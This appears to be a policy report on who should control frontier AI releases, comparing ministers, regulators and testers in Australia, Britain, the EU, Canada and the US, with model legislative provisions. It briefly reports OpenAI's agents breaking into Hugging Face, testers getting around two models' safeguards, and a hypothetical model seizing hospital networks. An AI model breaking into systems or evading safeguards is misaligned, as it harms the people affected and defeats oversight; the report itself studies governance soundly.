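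The regulator would therefore depend on a minister's officials for much of its evidence. In the hospital case, it could act on Friday's finding only if the institute had chosen to test for that weakness and passed on the result. A minister who wanted to go easy on a developer would not need to direct the regulator, because giving the institute other priorities or too little money might be enough. The government also wants AI companies to train models in Australia, because it thinks this would give the authorities more "access and influence". The industry department could therefore be trying to attract a company while testing its models. The OECD sees this kind of conflict when a ministry that promotes mining also inspects the mines.

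One practical argument for the arrangement is that few people can test a frontier model well, and a regulator with its own laboratory would have to compete with the institute for them. The Australian Computer Society's chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked of the government's plan, "Where are those people?" Heller and Marcel found that countries short of oil experts did better technically when they kept those experts together. But scarce testers could work together in the regulator just as well as in the department.

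The Joint Select Committee's final report, which contains 46 recommendations, covers evaluation in more detail. According to *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, the committee wants evaluators to work inside the laboratories with "employee-like access" to systems and activities. A company that trains its models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia would then rely partly on bodies that answer to other governments. The committee also recorded evidence that export controls can affect Australia's access to advanced models, even when close allies impose them.

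It also recommends that where companies must report possible unauthorised activity to certain authorities, regulators should not be able to use that information to penalise them. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found. This should encourage companies to report promptly, though the regulator may know about a breach for months before it can prove it.

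Some of the most serious decisions might go to prosecutors and courts. After the Medicare breach, the government commissioned a rapid review by federal agencies and has accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One suggests considering criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their model from causing harm. The federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime over the breach and had not opened an investigation.

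The Australian government has not published a draft bill. Mayger (2026) reported in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, on the day of the announcement, that the government is writing the legislation and will include the regulator in it. More details are due by the end of 2026, and ministers intend to introduce the bill in 2027. It is not yet publicly known who will appoint the regulator's head, whether a minister will be able to direct it, or who will write the detailed standards. Ministers have spoken of penalties but have not said that anyone will be able to delay or block a release. The committee's proposal to license data centres and other AI infrastructure does not specify who would issue the licences. As with Australia's environmental agency, the most contested power could shift to a different decision-maker before the law passes.

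### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists and tests many of the leading models before their release, by agreement with their developers. In October 2026 the AI minister, Narayan, told parliament that the government had been working with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The institute was by then evaluating the latest ones, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A regulator with a statutory right to inspect would not have needed such talks, although that right would be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or customers in Britain.

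The institute cannot stop a release either. In a House of Lords exchange included in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos. Some of these could have yielded instructions for making dangerous substances, but the company went ahead with the release. The member wanted the institute to have a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch. It is unclear from the question whether Anthropic had fixed the weaknesses first, which matters because a voluntary system can work if developers act on testers' findings.

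In the hospital case, then, British testers could warn the company and the minister, and the minister could telephone the company's chief executive. Narayan made this kind of appeal publicly when he told developers "do not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

Ministers have complete formal control over the institute because no law establishes it as a body separate from them. They can reorganise it, as they did much of the surrounding government in July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new administration disbanded the science and technology department. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) describes the questions that followed about funding and strategy. Ministers also control the institute's budget. They announced a further £120 million for it in October (The Straits Times,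 *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), and a later government could withdraw money as easily.

The prime minister can decide when the public hears the institute's warnings. Late in 2026 Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement. He then asked the institute to publish its letter briefing him on the risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. No statute would have required him to release a warning that embarrassed the government, and the institute's staff would have had little protection if they had published it themselves.

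Policy is also moving closer to the prime minister. An AI Taskforce under Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, reports directly to Burnham, who will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. This makes it clear whom voters should blame, and it puts the officials who test models in the same chain of command as the politicians who negotiate with the developers. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, but he had no power to compel them.

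### Attempts to give the institute a legal role

The government has not introduced a bill on frontier AI. When a member of the Lords asked about AI legislation in July 2026, the minister pointed to a bill on regulation for growth and to the institute's existing work, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. Members of both houses therefore tried to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before parliament. The bill updates security rules for essential services such as energy, health and water, extends them to data centres and more IT companies, and requires firms to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

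Twelve regulators would apply these rules, each in its own sector. *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*, by ADS, a trade association for aerospace and defence companies, explains that under the bill the minister could direct both the regulators and the firms they oversee to protect themselves against attacks or isolate high-risk systems. Some of these directions would remain partly secret for national security reasons. Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked whether parliament could scrutinise even the secret ones, and the minister answered "Yes". In a later letter, the minister described only the government's "default position" on copies of directions, and Spencer complained that this was slightly different (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate*, 2026). A default allows exceptions, which would probably include the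 directions that MPs most wanted to see.

Several members of the Lords proposed a role for the AI Security Institute. The texts are in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026):

- Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer, wanted certain digital companies to follow guidance from the institute, as well as from the data protection regulator, when they relied on AI products.
- Beeban Kidron would have let either body bring a small digital company within the rules if its service posed a disproportionate risk.
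- Dido Harding's amendment would have let either body ask for an extra report while a company was still dealing with an incident.

The clause 8 amendment was one of three that Tarassenko proposed on statutory powers for the institute. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* traces them to the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

None of the listed amendments would have let the institute keep a model off the market or made it independent. A minister can direct how a body inside government performs its statutory duties, unless the statute forbids this. The amendments would, however, have made the institute harder to abolish quietly, because ministers would have had to ask parliament to reassign its functions.

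Other members wanted more radical changes. John Birt, a former head of the BBC, proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which the government opposed. In the Commons, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed letting ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency (the text is in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, published by the campaign group ControlAI). His clause would have dealt with the hospital case more directly than the proposals for the institute, if the model ran in a British data centre and the danger counted as an emergency. It would have let a minister decide without any check by an expert body.

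The Lords committee discussed the bill on 1 and 3 September (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). In October Narayan said the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against loss of control of AI. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that he had announced no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled its own clause. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause would help the government learn how AI-related security incidents happen, and ministers would set the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry.

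Smith and Miller disagree about how far the clause reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and punish those that refuse. She argues that a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller works for a company that monitors AI agents, so he has an interest in stricter rules. He also reports that when Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked in the Commons for an example of an incident that the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

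Both readings can be reasonable if the clause authorises wide regulations and ministers plan to make narrow ones. Either way, the power belongs to the government, and neither Smith nor Miller describes any new power for the institute. The Lords had raised the question of giving the experts a legal basis, but the clause that followed gave ministers more power. Smith also objects that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which gave parliament very little time to examine it.

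Developers have some reason to worry about wide and uncertain powers. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. This suggests that a country with no leading developer of its own can lose early access, though regulation may not have caused every delay, and a delay may be worthwhile if it prevents harm. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* suggests that the bill was still not in force when Burnham appeared before MPs late in the year, so the final division of powers remains unsettled.

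### Ministers and the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 gives British ministers a more developed relationship with Ofcom, the communications regulator. The Act requires social networks, search engines and some other services to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. It covers some AI chatbots, such as those that search the web or let users share AI-generated content. Ofcom investigates companies and can fine them up to £18 million or 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can ask a court to restrict access to a service in Britain.

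Ministers do not decide whether a particular company has broken the Act, but they influence the standards that Ofcom applies. Ofcom drafts codes of practice, which describe how companies can comply, and sends them to the minister. The minister can direct Ofcom to change a draft for exceptional reasons of national security, public safety, public health or foreign relations. Parliament must then approve the changed code. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed directions on general public policy grounds, which would have let ministers impose almost any preference. Ministers can also publish a statement of strategic priorities, which Ofcom must take into account.

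In early 2026 the government sought a much wider power. Through amendments to a crime bill, it asked parliament to let ministers amend the Act itself by regulations to deal with illegal AI-generated content. People had used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexual images of real women and children, and the affair had revealed doubts about which chatbots the Act covered.

British lawyers call this a Henry VIII power, meaning that ministers can amend an Act through regulations. The government argued that it needed to act quickly because a new statute can take years and chatbots change in months. But MPs can usually only accept or reject regulations as a whole, so a minister can change a regulator's duties without MPs being able to amend the details. Such a power affects Ofcom less visibly than a direction would. Ofcom would still decide each case independently, but a minister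 could alter the scope of the law it applies.

The Act would not help much with the hospital case because it covers content that harms people online. A model that breaks into computers may never show a user anything illegal.

### The European Commission and its AI Office

The EU has gone furthest in giving a public body power over frontier models. Its AI Act of 2024 places duties on developers of "general-purpose" models, which can perform many tasks. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add other models.

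The Commission alone enforces these duties, and it gives the work to its AI Office. The office is part of one of the Commission's departments and has no separate legal existence. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026. It can now do the following:

- demand documents and information from a developer
- test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so
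- require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model
- fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

In the hospital case, the office could demand access to the model and the Commission could require the company to restrict it. But developers do not need a licence for a release, so the company could go ahead on Monday while officials were still studying the model. The EU's Court of Justice can review the Commission's decisions and cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

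A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the office to a dangerous model, but the Commission decides how to respond. The most important choices therefore resemble those that national ministers reserve for themselves, except that the politicians in charge are commissioners.

EU law protects the AI Office from national governments but not from its political superiors within the Commission. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so the French economy minister cannot order the Commission to spare a French developer. But the commissioners also negotiate trade with the United States, home to most of the leading developers, and propose changes to the AI Act. The office itself both enforces the rules and promotes the use of AI in Europe. If American officials threatened tariffs over a fine, the people deciding on the fine would be colleagues of those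 handling the tariffs.

Critics have therefore proposed a separate European agency, following Majone's argument that the Commission was becoming too political to make credible promises. The Court of Justice's warning about "prior compliance" in the German data protection case gives their proposal some support, because AI Office staff could also adjust their decisions to what they expect a commissioner to want. But that judgment interpreted a specific law about national authorities, and no equivalent rule binds the Commission in overseeing AI.

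Legal and practical arguments also support leaving the power with the Commission. Since its 1958 *Meroni* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice has limited how far EU institutions may delegate discretionary powers to other bodies. In 2014 it relaxed this limit by accepting an agency's power to ban certain financial trades under precise conditions. A decision to withdraw a frontier model might involve too much judgment to fit such conditions. A new agency would also take years to build, and might find it harder than the Commission to confront the world's largest companies.

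National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on AI systems, for example in recruitment or medical devices, but they cannot fine a developer for breaching the duties on general-purpose models. Each country must have at least one authority to supervise the market and one to oversee the bodies that certify products. The Act requires these authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias" and to have enough money and expertise. Several governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming them.

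This wording is weaker than the "complete independence" that EU law requires of data protection authorities. It could mean that a minister may not interfere in individual cases, or only that officials must not favour a company. The difference may matter where a government places its authority inside a ministry. Germany's government chose the Bundesnetzagentur, which already has strong protection for its energy work, but the EU rules that provide it do not cover AI. For some sensitive uses, including biometric systems in policing, the Act requires supervisors with the same independence as data protection authorities. The stronger protection makes sense in those fields because the police minister is often the user of the technology.

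### Canada's lapsed bill

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, would have left nearly all decisions to ministers. The industry minister could have demanded records, ordered a company to commission an audit, and ordered it to stop using a "high-impact" system or making it available if there was a serious risk of imminent harm. The cabinet would have decided by regulation which systems counted as high-impact and written the rules for administrative penalties. Courts could have fined companies up to C$25 million or 5 per cent of their global revenue for the worst offences.

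The bill also provided for an AI and Data Commissioner, a senior official of the industry department whose role was to "assist the Minister". The minister could choose whether to designate a commissioner and whether to delegate powers to them. If the minister had delegated the hospital case, the commissioner could have ordered the company to withdraw the model, provided it was a high-impact system. But the minister could have told the commissioner what to do, or not delegated the power.

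Critics, including the law professor Teresa Scassa, objected that this was not independent oversight. The industry department was responsible for promoting Canadian AI, so the same minister would have been encouraging companies and policing them. The government replied that enforcement would raise new policy questions in the early years, and that policymakers needed to work closely with enforcers. That is a real difficulty with a new technology, but it would have justified a temporary arrangement with a review date better than a permanent one.

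In November 2023 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that would have extended the Act to general-purpose systems and written more of the commissioner's powers into it, allowing the commissioner to do more than assist the minister. But the post would have stayed inside the department, without a fixed term or limits on dismissal. The bill died when parliament's session ended in January 2025. Canada's AI Safety Institute, which the government launched in November 2024, is also part of the industry department and has no power to regulate companies.

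### Voluntary promises and private auditors in the United States

The main federal arrangement for frontier AI in the United States is a voluntary White House accord that President Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump said he would name someone to supervise the accord. Breaking the accord is not illegal, so the supervisor cannot use it to fine a company or order one to hold back a model.

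Federal testing is also voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the commerce department, evaluates models under agreements with developers. In the hospital case, the center could report its findings, and the president could put great pressure on the company, which may want government contracts or help with foreign sales. That pressure might work faster than a statute, but the public would have no published order to examine and the company would have nothing to challenge in court.

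The Federal Trade Commission could sue a developer that misled customers about safety, but it could act only after the event, and its case would depend on what the company had promised. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the commission's members at will, and could also dismiss the leaders of any new federal AI regulator with the power to fine.

States have more freedom in designing institutions. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, already requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office. The state's elected attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. No official approves a model before its release.

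Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the attorney general designate private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would gain a defence in lawsuits over certain harms caused by their models. The attorney general could revoke an organisation's designation. Illinois's SB 315 relies on independent auditors to check developers.

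Politicians have little influence over private auditors, since no governor appoints them or sets their budget. But if developers can choose and pay their auditors, an auditor who fails the hospital model may lose the client to a more lenient rival. Elected officials could reduce this risk by assigning auditors themselves, though they would then regain some of the influence that private auditing was supposed to remove. An auditor also cannot settle a question of values, such as how much risk to hospitals is acceptable in return for a model that finds new medicines. Under SB 813, private bodies would answer much of that question in the standards they wrote, but the attorney general would decide whether to designate those bodies.

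State arrangements are also exposed to federal politics. In December 2025 Trump ordered the justice department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy.

The table compares who would take each decision. "Unsettled" means the government has not published the rule or parliament has not finished considering it.

| Arrangement | Who sets the rules | Who evaluates models | Who can restrict a release | Who fines | Who can instruct whom |
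|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, November 2026 proposal | Parliament; author of the detailed standards unsettled | AI Safety Institute, in the industry department | Unsettled | New regulator | Ministers can instruct the department; their power over the regulator is unsettled |
| UK, AI Security Institute | No law specific to frontier models | The institute, if developers agree | Nobody has a specific power | Nobody has a specific power | Ministers can instruct the institute |
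| UK, Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Parliament, then ministers by regulations | Unsettled | Unsettled | Sector regulators for essential services; unsettled for AI developers | Minister can direct regulators and firms |
| UK, Online Safety Act | Parliament; Ofcom drafts the codes | Companies assess their own risks | A court, if Ofcom applies | Ofcom | Minister can direct changes to draft codes on limited grounds |
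| EU, general-purpose models | EU legislature; the Commission can approve codes | Developers, the AI Office and experts it appoints | Commission | Commission | Commissioners control the AI Office; governments may not instruct the Commission |
| Canada, lapsed 2022 bill | Parliament, then the cabinet by regulations | Developers, with audits on the minister's order | Minister, or the commissioner as delegate | Minister or delegate under the regulations; courts for offences | Minister can instruct the commissioner |
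| US, White House accord | Companies, by agreement with the president | Outside auditors; federal testers by separate agreement | Nobody, under the accord | Nobody, under the accord | President chooses the accord's supervisor |
| California, SB 813 as introduced | Private bodies that the attorney general designates | The same private bodies | Nobody; a body can refuse to certify a developer | Nobody; an uncertified developer lacks the legal defence | Attorney general can remove a body's designation |

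## Dividing decisions between minister and regulator in a frontier AI law

Australia and Britain have not settled who, if anyone, will be able to hold back a dangerous model. Experience with mines, pipelines and gas fields could help them decide, although some of it applies to AI much better than the rest.

### How far the evidence from natural resources carries over

Frontier AI, like oil, needs enormous investment by very few firms. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected rules on the largest training runs to concern 5 to 10 companies, and thought a run in 2030 might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A regulator that deals with the same few firms every year is easy to capture, but it can examine each model individually, as mine inspectors examine each pit. Governments also promote the industries they regulate. OpenAI is involved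 in building a massive data centre outside Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), while Australian ministers design a regulator to police the company.

The best democratic argument for letting ministers award oil licences does not apply to the release of AI models. That argument was that a licence sells public property, but a government that allows a model's release sells nothing.

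Broken government promises also threaten an AI developer less than a pipeline company, because the developer can keep its model out of a country whose rules it dislikes and sell it elsewhere. Credible commitment is therefore a good reason to protect decisions on data centres from ministers, since data centres are hard to move, but a weaker reason to protect decisions on model releases. In a country with no leading developer of its own, the greater danger is that a foreign company threatens to stay away and the minister gives in.

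Foreign developers are also harder to watch. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI did not tell Australia about the June Medicare breach until September 2026, when it wrote to a general inbox that officials checked once a day. A mines inspector can visit the mine, but an AI regulator may not be able to inspect a developer based abroad. An AI regulator may also need secret intelligence, which a mines inspector rarely does, to find out whether a hostile state already has a similar model.

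A minister or regulator may also have to restrict an AI model within days, whereas British ministers have sometimes decided on infrastructure more than a year late. The harm could come within weeks of a release, while a mine's pollution may take twenty years to appear. If ministers prefer to keep decisions that bring early gains and late harm, they should be more willing to delegate the decision to restrict a model.

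British ministers reverse their inspectors in about 5 or 6 per cent of cases, but this is weak evidence of how often they would reverse an AI regulator. The ways in which ministers and regulators influence each other are more likely to carry over, because they depend on elections and careers rather than on the subject being regulated. For example, ministers find published advice harder to ignore, and a regulator may give way to a minister's power even if no minister has ever used it.

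### Nine decisions the law must assign

The table proposes a division of the main decisions. In several of them both sides have a part.

| Decision | Minister | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Proposes the level of unacceptable harm, which parliament approves | Writes the tests |
| Access for evaluators | Negotiates with other governments | Decides what evaluators need to see |
| Findings on a model | No part | Decides |
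| Release | Can override on limited grounds | Decides first |
| Emergency suspension | Can suspend | Can suspend and extend |
| Incident investigation | Supplies secret evidence | Investigates |
| Penalties | Proposes the scale in advance | Imposes them or asks a court to |
| Publication | Can withhold passages for security | Publishes everything else |
| National security exemptions | Decides, for the state's own use | Keeps a record |

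How much harm a society will risk for a useful product is a question of values. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, sets numerical thresholds for that harm. It defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. Engineers have no special standing to decide whether the threshold should be 50 people or 5, but they know which tests would show that a model has reached it.

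Statutes become outdated quickly, which is the argument for letting the regulator set the whole threshold. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that many thresholds based on computing power would have missed the first "reasoning" models, although these were clearly at the frontier. This justifies letting the regulator replace a technical measure, but not letting it choose an acceptable number of deaths. The American bill allows the official in charge to raise its computing threshold but not to lower it. The official would need to lower it if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

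The regulator should decide on both access and findings, because a minister who can refuse access can prevent an unwelcome finding without disputing any evidence. There is a serious argument for involving ministers in access, since a foreign developer may cooperate only under an agreement between governments, which only ministers can negotiate. They should be free to negotiate such agreements, but not to excuse a company from a test. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when evaluators and companies disagree, the company may offer alternative evidence and an impartial arbiter then decides. An evaluator who still lacked something important could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a company would gain little by withholding evidence.

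Findings can also contain a hidden value judgment. Under the FRONTIER Act, assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Someone who considers this a political question could reasonably want a minister to answer it. A better solution is to ask assessors a narrower question, such as whether the model can take over a hospital's network without expert help.

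The hardest decision to assign is whether to allow a model's release. The regulator should decide first, because it has the evidence, can act within days and has no trade deal to protect. But restricting a release may delay a medicine or leave local firms behind foreign rivals, and voters cannot dismiss the regulator for those losses. There is no agreed way to weigh them against the danger of releasing the model, which justifies giving the minister a limited override.

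The law must also say what happens when nobody decides. Belfield suggests that regulators could eventually decide whether to authorise the release of high-risk models, based on independent tests. A slow official blocks the release if it needs permission. But if a company may release a model unless somebody objects, a minister who favours the company only has to slow the regulator down for the release to go ahead.

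In an *emergency*, either the regulator or the minister should be able to suspend a model. The minister may have intelligence that the regulator lacks, but may also prefer to ignore a danger that the regulator sees. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that outside evaluators can now examine systems and issue warnings but cannot stop a system, and they propose a supervisor with that authority. A short time limit on suspensions would meet most of the objection that a false alarm could shut down software hospitals depend on, and that only an elected minister should take such a risk.

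*Incident investigation* should be independent because the government may be partly at fault. In the Medicare case, a department had left an old portal exposed and officials were slow to read their email. The prime minister's department led the review, and ministers published its recommendations but not the full report. According to Information Age, the prime minister suggested this was for national security reasons. Security agencies do hold evidence that a regulator could not gather alone. A regulator that had approved the model would also be investigating its own mistake, but that is a better argument for a separate investigator than for a minister.

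*Penalties* depend on what a company did, so the regulator or a court should impose them. A small country might want its minister to be able to waive a fine if the developer's home government threatens tariffs over it, because the fine is then a matter of foreign policy and the regulator cannot negotiate. But that power would invite such threats, and the minister could no longer reply that the law left no choice.

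Publishing how a model breaks into a network could help attackers, and the regulator may not know which details matter most. The minister should therefore be able to withhold passages. Rosenbacke and colleagues sensibly limit secrecy to the content of a record, so that its existence is always public.

*National security exemptions* should be the minister's decision, because the minister is responsible for defence and sees the secret evidence. The best argument against this is Israel's use of a security clause for commercial gas fields. The law can reduce the risk of exemptions serving commercial ends by limiting them to the state's own use of a model. The army could then use a model that the company is still barred from selling to the public.

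### One model under four laws

In a hypothetical case, a foreign company called Merrow Systems wants to release a model called Merrow 5. The law classes a model's cyber capability as dangerous if it takes control of a hospital-standard network, without expert help, in at least 10 per cent of attempts. The AI Authority tests Merrow 5 on 100 such networks, and the model takes control of 31. The authority therefore wants to restrict sales to vetted security firms. The trade minister, who is also responsible for AI, is asking Merrow's home country to lower its tariffs on steel. That country's government wants the model on general sale, and the minister agrees.

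If the law makes release a *reserved decision*, the authority can only recommend the restriction. The minister reads the report and approves the release. The minister has to sign the decision, but the public sees the figure of 31 only if the law requires the advice to be published. A hospital that sues can argue that the minister ignored the test results, or that the statute does not allow the minister to consider trade. If the statute refers only to the public interest, the judges may well accept that cheaper steel is part of it.

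Under a power of *unrestricted direction*, the minister tells the authority to lift the restriction it has already placed on the model. The authority then publishes a notice saying that it has reviewed the case. Merrow 5 goes on sale, and unless somebody leaks the direction, the public believes that the experts changed their minds. The hospital would have to sue the authority. It might learn of the direction during the case, but a judge would have little to test because the power has no stated grounds. In time the authority may start asking the minister before it restricts a model, and not impose restrictions the minister opposes.

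The third law has a *published and limited override*. The minister must accept the figure of 31, and may lift the restriction only if an essential service would otherwise fail or if the country needs the model to defend itself against an attack already under way. The minister may not lift it for trade reasons. The minister might claim that hospitals need Merrow 5 to protect themselves, but outsiders can check that the restriction already lets security firms use the model on hospitals' behalf. Anyone reading the published order could see that the case was weak, and a court could set the order aside before the model went on sale.

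Under *exclusive competence within a policy statement*, the authority decides alone but must take account of general guidance that the minister published earlier. Suppose the guidance requires it to give weight to domestic firms' access to new models. The authority could let some exporters use Merrow 5 under supervision and still keep it from the public. The minister can change the guidance for later models but not for this one. A court can check whether the authority followed the guidance and whether the guidance is general, since a statement that only Merrow 5 could satisfy would be a specific direction.

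| Law | Who decides | Outcome for Merrow 5 | What the public learns | What a court can review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved decision | Minister | General sale | Minister's decision; the advice only if the law requires it | Whether the minister considered the evidence and whether trade may count |
| Unrestricted direction | Minister, through the authority | General sale | The authority's notice, and perhaps nothing about the minister | The authority's decision; very little about the direction |
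| Published, limited override | Authority, unless a listed ground applies | Restricted | The finding, and any override with its reasons | Whether the ground exists and the minister accepted the finding |
| Exclusive competence within a policy statement | Authority | Restricted, with some supervised use | The guidance and the authority's reasons | Whether the authority followed the guidance and the evidence |

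The minister may have a good case, because voters might accept a higher risk to hospitals if the tariffs would close a steelworks. Under the last two laws, the minister would have to ask parliament to legislate for Merrow 5 and defend the bill in public. Canada's parliament passed a law within two days to restart the Chalk River reactor, so the need for speed alone does not justify an unrestricted direction.

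### Model provisions and their weak points

These provisions combine exclusive competence over findings with a limited override on release.

1. *Parliament sets the level of harm that makes a model too dangerous for general sale. The minister may change it by regulations that both houses approve. The authority writes the tests and publishes them.* The authority could move the real threshold by choosing easier or harder tests, so it should have to consult before changing them.
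2. *Only the authority may find that a model crosses the threshold. It employs its own testers and may examine a model before release.* This would mean moving Australia's testers out of the industry department. The right to examine works only on companies that want to do business in the country.
3. *A developer gives 30 days' notice of a release, and the authority may restrict it. If the authority has not decided by then, it may take 30 more days, after which the developer may go ahead.* A government could help developers by leaving the authority short of staff. The opposite rule would turn the same shortage into a ban.
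4. *The authority or the minister may suspend a model for 14 days. Only the authority may extend this, to 45 days at most. It must rehearse a suspension every year.* Rosenbacke and colleagues want independent observers at such tests, because a power to stop that nobody has tried may not work. A suspension cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so a model that the developer gives away needs a decision before its release.
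5. *The minister may override a restriction only on the listed grounds. The minister must accept the authority's finding and publish a signed order, which takes effect after ten working days unless a court stops it.* Ten days is too long during an attack. Any exception for urgent cases would tempt ministers to call every case urgent.
6. *The authority publishes every message from a minister or a minister's staff about a pending case within seven days.* The rule would not catch a remark at dinner, or a warning that the minister asked the developer to pass on.
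7. *The minister may withhold details for security reasons, but not the fact that a finding, override or exemption exists. A judge may read the full text.* Judges are often reluctant to contradict ministers on security.
8. *Members, including the chair, serve one seven-year term, and the government may dismiss them only for misconduct or incapacity. A levy on developers pays for the authority.* Secure posts attract party allies, as the European evidence on appointments suggests. A levy on so few companies could also make the authority anxious to keep them in the country.

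A law should also protect companies that report their own mistakes. Australia's announcement did not mention limits on how officials may use information in incident reports, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), although the government's review recommended exploring protections for reports of incidents and near misses. Without such protections, a developer that discovers a breach has a reason to consult its lawyers before reporting it.

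### What must change in the United States

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the eighth provision would fail in a federal American law. Exclusive competence would mean little if the president could dismiss whoever refused to release Merrow 5. According to Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026), the ruling did not directly decide whether lower officials can be protected from dismissal, and Congress might still try to protect them, but the ruling opens the way to challenges to their protection too.

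An American law therefore has to depend more on written duties and courts, and less on secure tenure for officials. Accounting Today's *Supreme Court expands president's power to fire officials* reports that the Court has reduced agencies' power to regulate under unclear laws and limited their use of in-house judges. So Congress should put the threshold in the statute, and it is safer for the ordinary courts to impose penalties.

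The FRONTIER Act follows much of this advice. It gives the emergency power openly to a politician, the commerce secretary. The secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the secretary would appoint, but the under secretary cannot block the decision. The secretary can suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment. A longer suspension needs a written finding and lapses after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding. The secretary must send Congress each order within three days and publish final orders, though with redactions. Nobody in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk in any other way.

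These rules restrain a secretary who wants to stop a model much more than one who wants to release it. The secretary "may" issue an order but never has to, and the provisions on emergency orders do not require the secretary to explain a decision not to act. If Merrow 5 were an American case, the secretary could protect the trade talks by leaving the warning unanswered. Congress could improve the bill by requiring the secretary to publish a reasoned answer within a few days of any warning. A court could enforce that duty regardless of whom the president had appointed.

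The bill would also leave states much less room to create an independent regulator. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that states could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The House sent the bill to its committees on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee.

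### Can independent evaluators escape ministerial control?

If a president can dismiss any regulator, one response is to move the evaluation outside government. An independent verification organisation, or IVO, is a private body licensed to assess whether an AI system meets set criteria. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would each have to hire one. The IVO would assess the developer every six months, and if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

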